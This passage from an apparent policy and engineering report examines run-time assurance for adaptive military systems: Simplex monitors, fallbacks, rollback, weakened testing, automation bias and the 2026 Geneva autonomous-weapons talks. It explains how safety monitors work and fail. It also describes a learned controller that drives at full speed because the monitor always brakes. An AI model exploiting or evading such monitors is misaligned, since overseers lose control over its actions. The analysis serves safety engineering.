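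Stopping runs early also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a pilot stops 10 of 50 runs, and the other 40 end safely. The software's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on how many of the stopped runs would have ended badly. Testers can replay those runs in a simulator, but the flights were supposed to check how well the simulator handles unusual manoeuvres.

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends involving operators early in both development and testing, according to the magazine. A pilot who has seen an odd manoeuvre many times in the simulator may be better able to tell whether it is dangerous. That experience becomes less useful whenever an update changes how the software flies.

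## Limits and fallbacks while the system is running

Run-time assurance keeps a system within limits during use, even if engineers can't prove in advance that its controller will always behave safely. A monitor checks the system's state many times a second, and when the system nears a safety limit, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time assurance because testing and formal proof can't cover everything a learned system may encounter after release.

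One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce a design that can supervise a neural network in the same way.

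### The Simplex design

The Simplex design has four parts. A learned controller drives the vehicle most of the time and can be as complex as its designers want. A trusted controller does something simple, such as braking. A monitor compares the vehicle's state with the limits, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the brakes and steering.

This suits adaptive systems because the monitor and the trusted controller don't depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can load new weights without verifying the safety mechanism again. The X-62A test aircraft benefited from this separation. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, and this core system, first proven in the late 1990s, didn't change when the aircraft was upgraded for machine learning in 2022.

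The separation covers only the limits that the monitor checks. If the monitor checks only that a mine-hunting vehicle stays inside its search area, the vehicle can still miss mines.

### When the switch has to happen

Suppose an unmanned ground vehicle drives towards the edge of its permitted area at 10 metres a second. The trusted controller brakes at 5 metres a second squared, but half a second passes before the brakes take effect. The vehicle covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so the switch must happen at least 15 metres from the edge. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a braking rate *b*, the distance is:

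*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Small changes in the assumptions can make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 15 m |
| Speed of 20 metres a second | 50 m |
| Wet ground that halves the braking rate | 25 m |
| Delay of one second | 20 m |
| Position error of up to 3 metres | 18 m |
| Learned controller accelerates at 2 metres a second squared during the delay | 17.4 m |

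A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second, 12 metres from the edge, is still within its limits but can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states from safe ones, in which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Before carrying out each command, the program predicts where it would take the vehicle. If the vehicle could still stop in time from there, the program carries out the command. Otherwise, it brakes.

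A formula is enough for this vehicle. For a more complicated one, the computer can simulate the fallback manoeuvre each time and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Longer simulations make the prediction more sensitive to noise.

The switching rule also needs a condition for handing control back to the learned controller. If that controller resumes as soon as the vehicle is safe again, the vehicle may alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating near the edge of the safe region. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

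### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on correct sensing, a valid model of the vehicle and a fallback that is safe to start from the vehicle's current state. If the software assumes dry ground and the ground is wet, the vehicle in the example starts to brake 15 metres from the edge and stops 10 metres beyond it. Designers can assume wet ground everywhere, but the vehicle must then slow down earlier even on dry ground.

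A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may be impossible for another. A ground vehicle or helicopter can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. Its fallback might be to circle in clear air, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

Engineers can check a fallback controller's plans while the system is running instead of proving in advance that the controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach. The system proceeds only if it has a checked plan for reaching safety. If the fallback controller can't produce a new plan that passes the checks, the system follows the last one that did. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback, but the checks still need correct sensing and a valid model.

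*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested, in simulation, a learned policy that kept about 65 small drones apart on crossing routes by changing their speeds. The researchers distorted the satellite-navigation data so that approaching drones seemed farther away than they were. Drones came within 100 metres of each other 0.02 times per episode with accurate data and 0.67 times under the worst distortion.

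Zongo and Wei tried two safeguards. Both first work out the most dangerous situation consistent with the distorted data. Action filtering replaces the policy's command if it would break a fixed safety rule in that situation, but it gave no measurable improvement. Observation filtering feeds that situation to the policy as if it were real. Averaged over all levels of distortion, this reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, but with accurate data it raised them from 0.02 to 0.08.

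Zongo and Wei think action filtering failed because the rule looked only one second ahead and interrupted longer manoeuvres that the policy had learned. They designed the rule by hand and added it after training, so the result does not show that action filters fail in general. Observation filtering has no separate guarantee because it relies on the policy to react well. Its designers also have to estimate how bad the data might become.

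### Flight tests of run-time assurance

The F-16 tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* used gradual blending instead of a sudden switch:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

λ is near 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If the pilot commands 5 g, the fallback commands 1 g and λ is 0.4, the aircraft receives a command for 3.4 g. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn.

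*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes five flights in September 2024 in which a pilot deliberately tried to exceed the software's limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling. In another, the software capped the pilot's commands at 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded slightly late. Designers therefore need to leave some margin between the software's limit and the point where harm begins. The 14 successful test points support only the claim that the failure rate is below 20%.

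In other tests, the safety system supervised software instead of a human pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used neural networks as the main controllers for drones standing in for spacecraft. NASA has tested a version of the safety system for drones flying over cities. This version works independently of the autopilot and can carry out an emergency plan automatically or through the pilot, according to Ancel et al. (2024).

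In August 2026, a language model commanded real quadcopters inside a netted cage. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports that the safety software enforced a geofence, a ceiling of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres a second, and that a human pilot could override it by radio. In one trial, the software rejected a target that the drone could not safely reach, and the model stopped trying. Low speed makes such limits much easier to enforce. At 2 metres a second, the ground vehicle in the example would need only 1.4 metres to stop.

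### What a monitor can and cannot check

A geofence is easy to monitor because a computer can compare a measured position with a stored line. Engineers can define a violation exactly and calculate how early to act. The same is true of limits on speed, altitude and a radio's transmission power. Combining many limits is harder. The Department of Defense says that defining the resulting safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

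There is no comparable check for whether a person is a civilian, because civilian status depends on the law and on the person's role and conduct, which no sensor measures directly. A farmer with a rifle and a fighter may look the same on camera, and a surrendering soldier has legal protection even in uniform.

Designers could add a second recognition model, but it would be another learned model, not a trusted controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components often share faults. If two models each misjudge 5% of people and their errors are unrelated, both misjudge 0.25% of people. If they fail on the same people, the figure remains 5%.

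*Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared faults. This works well for detecting obstacles, since a laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes about 80 hours of flight tests of camera-based collision avoidance at two outdoor sites. Such tests can show whether aircraft stay far enough apart, but measuring distance can't establish a person's identity.

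Even a fairly accurate model makes many mistakes when most people are civilians. In a group of 990 civilians and 10 fighters, a model with a 5% error rate would label about 50 civilians as fighters. Designers can limit where and when a weapon operates, or require a person to identify each target. Limits on place and time reduce the opportunities for error but don't make identification more reliable.

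### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an input lies from the training data. Suppose a detector uses only echo strength, which averaged 0.5 in training with a standard deviation of 0.1, and flags anything more than three standard deviations from that average. It would flag an echo of 0.9 but not a new type of mine with an echo of 0.5, however unusual its shape. Practical detectors compare many features, often the network's internal activations, but they can still miss differences those features don't capture.

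False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If echo strengths follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of ordinary inputs lie beyond three standard deviations, so a sensor that checks ten inputs a minute would raise 39 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to about one a day, but the detector no longer flags the echo of 0.9. If the daily number of alarms rises from 39 to 150, something about the surroundings or the sensor has probably changed.

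Abstention means giving no answer when the model's confidence is too low. It works best if the confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a team chooses a threshold on a familiar seabed and then moves to a new one:

| | Familiar seabed | New seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model always answers | 50 | 200 |
| Objects on which it abstains | 100 | 150 |
| Errors avoided by abstaining | 35 | 60 |
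| Error rate on the remaining objects | 1.7% | 16.5% |

Abstention removes most of the errors on the familiar seabed, but on the new one the model is often wrong with high confidence. The team needs labelled examples from the new seabed to correct the threshold, but has none on arrival. An opponent can make the problem worse by keeping misleading inputs within the familiar range. In Zongo and Wei's simulation, the distorted data could resemble ordinary, well-spaced traffic, so a detector might have missed it while near-collisions increased thirtyfold.

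Abstaining also requires someone or something else to handle the case. A mine-hunting team can put a doubtful object on a list for divers. A moving vehicle has to act within the next half-second, so for its controller, abstaining means using a fallback.

### Limits on learning

Besides using a monitor to limit what a system does, engineers can limit what it learns, for example by restricting which weights may change and by how much. Suppose only the last layer of a network may learn, and its output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs between 0 and 1. If each weight may move at most 0.002 from its approved value, the output can't change by more than 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. If earlier layers also learn, their changes can combine, and a useful limit is much harder to calculate.

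Engineers have to measure how far the weights have moved from the approved version, not from the previous update. Otherwise, 100 updates of 0.002 in the same direction could move each weight by 0.2 and the output by 20. A tight limit also prevents large changes that would be useful.

The monitor, the trusted controller and the safety limits should stay fixed while the learned controller changes. The learning program also needs a record of when the trusted controller was in charge. Suppose training rewards a vehicle for speed, and the monitor always brakes in time. The learned controller may come to drive at full speed towards every boundary because its training never includes the consequences of failing to brake. It would then depend on the monitor for ordinary driving, and would be dangerous if the monitor failed. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out how best to include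 run-time assurance in training.

Engineers can set conditions under which learning stops, such as a rise in unfamiliar inputs or frequent interventions by the monitor. A radio could stop learning when it receives no acknowledgements, because without them it has no feedback on which choices worked. But the system keeps using its latest weights after learning stops, and they may already be faulty.

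Public guidance on these limits is thin. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends run-time assurance for systems that learn during use, but its sections on run-time assurance and on such learning don't say how far weights may change or when a system should return to an earlier version. Collins Aerospace and its partners in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme listed safety constraints on adaptation among their aims, but that is not evidence that such constraints work.

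### Returning to an approved version

A rollback trigger is a rule for restoring approved weights without waiting for engineers. The device could run regression tests after every update and restore the old weights if the new version misses a mine that the old one found.

The device can also count the monitor's interventions. Suppose an approved version needs an average of two per 100 hours, and six within 100 hours trigger a rollback. If interventions occur independently, a version that is just as good will trigger a rollback by chance in about 1.7% of 100-hour periods. A version that needs three times as many interventions will trigger a rollback in only 55% of them. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but reject more good ones.

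A rollback has to restore the device's memory as well as its weights. If an opponent has distorted a radio's estimate of the interference, the radio may keep choosing bad channels even with the approved weights, until the operator clears that estimate. Rolling back also restores any weakness that the update had fixed, so an opponent who can provoke a rollback may be able to reuse an old attack.

### When fallbacks conflict

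A fallback that is safe in a test area may be dangerous in war. A vehicle that stops on a road can block the convoy behind it or remain exposed to the enemy. A drone that returns home needs enough energy and a reliable estimate of its position. At an airspeed of 20 metres a second, it covers 10 kilometres in 500 seconds in still air, but needs 1,000 seconds against a headwind of 10 metres a second. A battery reserve of 600 seconds is enough in still air but would run out before the drone got home in that wind.

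Asking a person takes time and a working link. If an answer takes 20 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 200 metres in that time, so it may have to stop before the answer arrives. Even with a good link, the person may not have enough time or information to decide.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. With separate safety systems, the aircraft might avoid the ground first and cross the geofence as a result. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

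An opponent can trigger a fallback on purpose. If a vehicle stops for every obstacle, a cheap obstacle can stop a convoy. If a drone returns to base whenever it loses its link, jamming the link ends its mission. Designers could require two different sensors to confirm an obstacle, which makes false stops less likely but may delay a necessary stop.

Auto GCAS involves a similar trade-off. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore allowed an automatic manoeuvre only if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. They also blocked it during landing and refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it needed had failed. The pilot can still fly the aircraft in those situations, whereas an unmanned vehicle without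 a link has only the fallbacks its designers chose before the mission.

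## Fielding adaptive systems under operational pressure

It takes time to label data and to test and approve an update, and an armed force at war may decide that it can't wait. This decision is sometimes right, because the old model keeps failing while engineers test its replacement, and people may die as a result.

### The case for speed

Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times. For a unit under drone attack, a detector that no longer recognises the enemy's drones is as dangerous as one with a software fault.

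Suppose 100 drones attack a unit each week, and its detector misses 30 of them because the enemy has changed the drones' shape. Engineers have an update that should miss only 10, but one update in ten is faulty and would miss 60. A full test takes a week and catches every faulty update. If this one fails, the unit keeps the old version.

If the unit skips the test, it has a 90% chance of avoiding 20 misses in the first week, which is 18 fewer misses on average. It also has a 10% chance of 30 extra misses a week until someone notices the fault, which is 3 more a week on average. Skipping the test therefore reduces misses on average if the unit would notice a faulty update in less than six weeks.

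The case for speed is therefore strongest where failures are visible and the unit can quickly restore the old version. A drone that gets through is hard to overlook, but a missed mine or a civilian whom the model labels as a fighter may never appear in a record, so a faulty update could stay in service for months. The calculation also omits false alarms and the possibility that an enemy learns to exploit the fault. Units usually have options between a full test and none. If one day of regression tests caught most faulty updates, the unit would get much of the protection of a full test with a seventh of the delay.

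### US policy since 2025

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the operational test office, DOT&E, from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. His memo called the functions he was cutting redundant, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services run most operational tests, so testing continues. But DOT&E checks their work independently and can demand extra tests of autonomous weapons. It now has about half the staff to do this, while updates are becoming more frequent.

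Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board therefore can't waive the operational testing that US law requires before a major weapon goes into full production, but it can waive the rules on retraining, version tracking and compressed models, which are department policy.

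The US armed forces' targeting doctrine changed in April 2026 without a public announcement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That account of current practice can be consistent with the chapter, which describes future systems.

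President Trump ordered the review of Directive 3000.09 in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available without delay.

The memorandum also sets demanding safeguards, requiring military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", where test results are least informative about a trained model. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard test methods. Suppliers may not materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The plan for a national AI test range, however,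 depends on available funding. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the revised directive was due by 3 September. It had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. No release has been widely reported since. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret. Until a revision appears, the 2023 text remains the public standard.

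Autonomous Warfare Command's planners intend to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, only a year after Hegseth announced the command. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but Vincent reports that the planners wrote in their November memo that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to build unmanned systems rapidly and "operationalize adaptation". The published wording doesn't mention testing, but it is only one sentence and omits most details. Hegseth also issued guidance in November to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, a process that Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes as historically slow.

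Together, these documents make a delay harder to justify and leave fewer people to argue for one, although none of them requires a unit to field a model it knows is unsafe.

### How safeguards weaken

A shorter test passes many more bad versions. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a version fails in 3% of runs. Its chance of completing 299 runs without a failure is about one in 9,000. If a deadline cuts the test to 60 runs, that chance rises to about one in six. The certificate may look the same in both cases unless it states the number of runs.

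Waivers have a similar effect. If three independent checks each catch 80% of faulty updates, 0.8% of them get through all three. If a commander waives one check, 4% get through, and with two waived, 20% do. Each waiver may be reasonable in its own emergency, but waivers become dangerous when the emergency lasts for years and nobody restores the checks, particularly if the system has worked so far. A run of good results under a waiver gives little evidence about rare failures, yet it makes the next waiver easier to grant.

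Units also take equipment to places where nobody has tested it. A commander who needs to clear a strait this week will use the mine detector available, even if it was last tested in another sea. That may be better than sending divers in with no idea where the mines are, as long as the commander knows that the old detection rate doesn't apply and orders a second search. Under pressure, people tend to pass on the detection rate without the conditions under which it was measured.

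People assigned to check each output may have too little time. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to the Post's reporting in IANS. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Ten teams splitting the list and working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target. The report doesn't describe how many people checked the targets or what other intelligence they had, so the figures show only how quickly a list can grow beyond what reviewers can check.

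### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

According to the British inquiry, the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising these missiles were broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's signal. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and less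 on false alarms.

In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, criticised Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, in which crews learned to trust the software. It also noted that, with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries in the war, the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to occur. To show with 95% confidence that a given fault occurs less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without the fault.

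Patriot did not learn, and its crews used the same software from day to day. The shootings are evidence about how people supervise fast automation and about rules suited to the wrong threat, but not about learning systems. A model that changed every week would make the crew's job harder, because they would also have to work out how its behavior had changed.

### Automation bias and time pressure

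Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65% of the time, although the other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

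Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task closer to targeting. Participants saw a series of pictures, each for less than a second, and had to remember which showed enemies and which civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They had no good reason to believe the robot, although they were not soldiers and no lives were at stake.

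Unlike that study, Rice and Keller's 2009 study compared hurried people with unhurried ones. It found that people relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. This can be the better policy, for example if the aid is right 95% of the time and a hurried person is right 70% of the time. It becomes the worse policy when unfamiliar conditions reduce the aid's accuracy below the person's, and the person may have no time to notice the drop.

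Experience of AI has an uneven effect on how much people rely on its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a study that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. A short course before deployment might therefore leave operators overconfident, though the study surveyed the public and did not test such a course.

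Giving operators fewer outputs to check, more time for the doubtful ones, and a source of evidence other than the model is a better remedy than telling them to be careful. A second screen that shows the same model's confidence is not a separate source of evidence.

### When an update changes what the operator has learned

Good operators learn where a model fails and check those cases themselves. An update can make this knowledge wrong even if it improves the model.

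Suppose an operator reviews 100 sonar images, of which 10 show rock and 90 show sand. The operator has learned that the old model is useless over rock, checks every rock image and corrects every error there. The operator accepts whatever the model reports over sand. After an update, the results change:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 10 rock images | 10 | 0 |
| Errors on 90 sand images | 0 | 5 |
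| Accuracy of the model alone | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the operator's checks | 100% | 95% |

The model now makes half as many errors, but the team makes five, up from none, because the operator spends time on rock images that no longer need it and misses the new errors on sand.

In experiments with people, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) found that an update that raised the model's accuracy could lower the team's performance if it introduced errors where the old version had been right. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. To increase compatibility, they penalise new errors more heavily than old ones during training. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and a force that needs a large change in the model's behaviour can't also have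 full compatibility.

Frequent updates leave operators little time to relearn where a model makes errors. If a model with a 5% error rate is updated weekly, an operator who sees 20 outputs a week will see about one error before the next version arrives, and will learn from it only if someone points it out. Engineers could help by listing the kinds of input on which the old and new versions disagree. With online learning, no such list exists because no one has compared the versions.

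Change may also have a benefit, because operators may watch a system more closely if they know that it varies. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people noticed 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept switching between high and low, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Watching closely takes effort, though, and a unit adopts automation partly to save effort.

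### Legal reviews and responsibility

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but US policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers look at the weapon's expected effects and how troops will use it. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know what it will treat as a target.

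Article 36 does not define when a modified weapon becomes new. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), proposed that states review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The word "significant" was in dispute at the group's March 2026 session, which Stop Killer Robots addressed in *Box IV* (2026). The campaign wanted the draft's review measures to become legally binding.

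Whether an update is significant depends on which outputs change, not just how many. Suppose an update to a vehicle detector changes its answer on one image in 200. If the changes are all from one type of tank to another, the lawyers have little to reconsider. If the detector now labels tractors as tanks in all of those images, the weapon will attack civilian objects that the reviewed version would have left alone.

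If a model is frozen, with or without a memory, lawyers can review the same weapon that troops will use. A model retrained between missions can be reviewed again after each update, but a legal office that takes a month per review can't keep up with weekly updates. Reviewing only the updates that change what the weapon treats as a target would reduce the load. Online learning is the hardest to review because the weapon may change after every review, including during an attack.

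One answer is to review the learning procedure and its limits in advance. If a weapon can learn a better route but can't change its list of targets, area or duration, the original review might still cover it. The counterargument is that a review must determine a weapon's effects, and nobody can do that for behaviour the weapon hasn't learned yet. Which argument is stronger depends on how tight the limits are. A developer can easily show that learning can't move a geofence, but would find it very hard to show that learning can't alter what the model recognises as a tank.

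The 2025 draft took up this distinction. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would still allow online learning to improve navigation. It is less clear whether the limit covers a model that gradually classifies a wider range of objects as tanks.

People and states remain responsible for what these systems do. The draft declares that this responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and calls on states to investigate incidents. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Convicting a person is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Suppose a retrained model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. An engineer chose the training data, an officer approved the update after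 a shortened test, a commander used it in a new area, and an operator had only seconds to object. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Just Security likewise finds it unclear, in its example of the scattered tank formation, whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

Investigators can do little without good records, though records don't resolve the legal question. They need to know which version was running, what inputs it received, which tests were waived and who signed off. If the device learned during the mission and saved no copy of its weights, they may not be able to reproduce its decision.

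### The Geneva text and the missing words

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings on elements of a possible agreement.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a day that began with doubts over whether US and Russian opposition would allow any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). The report actually passed in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date was still the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock.

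Afterwards, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and named the United States and Russia among the states that had weakened it. The Post's investigation, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, also attributes the changes to those two delegations. They spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the text behind closed doors. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays the Post's account in Romanian, reports that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to react. The changes also removed a provision for people to check targets identified by AI before an attack.

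UN documents confirm part of this. The wording had appeared only recently:

| Text | Predictability and reliability |
|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | Neither word. States should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects |
| Draft of July 2026 | Paragraph 39(c) requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Final report of September 2026 | No reference to any of the four, according to Human Rights Watch |

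*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that participants in an informal meeting in January complained that the words were missing from the December draft. The evidence that the July draft included them is the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which urged states to keep the paragraph. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists that draft as circulated on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September.

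The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, supports the story of late deletions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. It did not name the delegations or specify the deleted words, so the claim about who removed them rests on Human Rights Watch and the Post's sources, which agree.

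The July wording would have required weapons' functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", which would be hardest to show for a weapon that learns in use. Some of that protection survives in other language. The chair told the same meeting that the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch reports that the text still calls for human control and judgement and restricts weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. The limit on changing mission parameters may also have survived in some form. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye says it understands paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised.

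The reported US position in Geneva is in some tension with Trump's memorandum, which requires AI to be reliable. The two are compatible if the US objects only to accepting that requirement internationally. A national policy is easier to waive, and other states can't invoke it.

### What states and the ICRC want

The ICRC considers the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but wants to add two rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but a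 weapon with an outdated estimate of the bus's role would attack it even after it had gone back to carrying civilians.

Support for a treaty has grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a formal proposal before the review conference in November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which uses drones with some autonomy in its defence, was among the states that supported or would accept new rules (LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026)). Austria argues that only a negotiating mandate can settle the open questions, and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law.

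Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full and that it sees no convincing argument for more restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and wants each state to decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye joined the September consensus on condition that the text creates no new obligations, and opposes using it as a step towards a treaty. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules in November. China and the United Kingdom welcomed the September report and called for a next step that all parties could accept, but neither demanded a treaty.

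Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever the technology, and it bars commanders from using weapons whose effects can't be limited. This gives some support to the argument that existing law is sufficient. The argument is weaker for learning systems, because general law doesn't specify how much testing a developer must do on an update or when learning must stop.

The review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended early on the 21st without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, which is a long time given that armed forces hope to update their models within days. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,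 called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and cited a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier.

### Escalation between fast systems

Two learning systems can keep triggering changes in each other, and an opponent may mistake an automatic response for a deliberate one. Estimates of how likely this is to start or widen a war are still largely conjecture, but wargames offer some evidence.

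The closest case is a wargame that the research organisation RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces with varying degrees of autonomy in a future crisis in East Asia, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This shows that such escalation can happen, but one game isn't enough to estimate how often.

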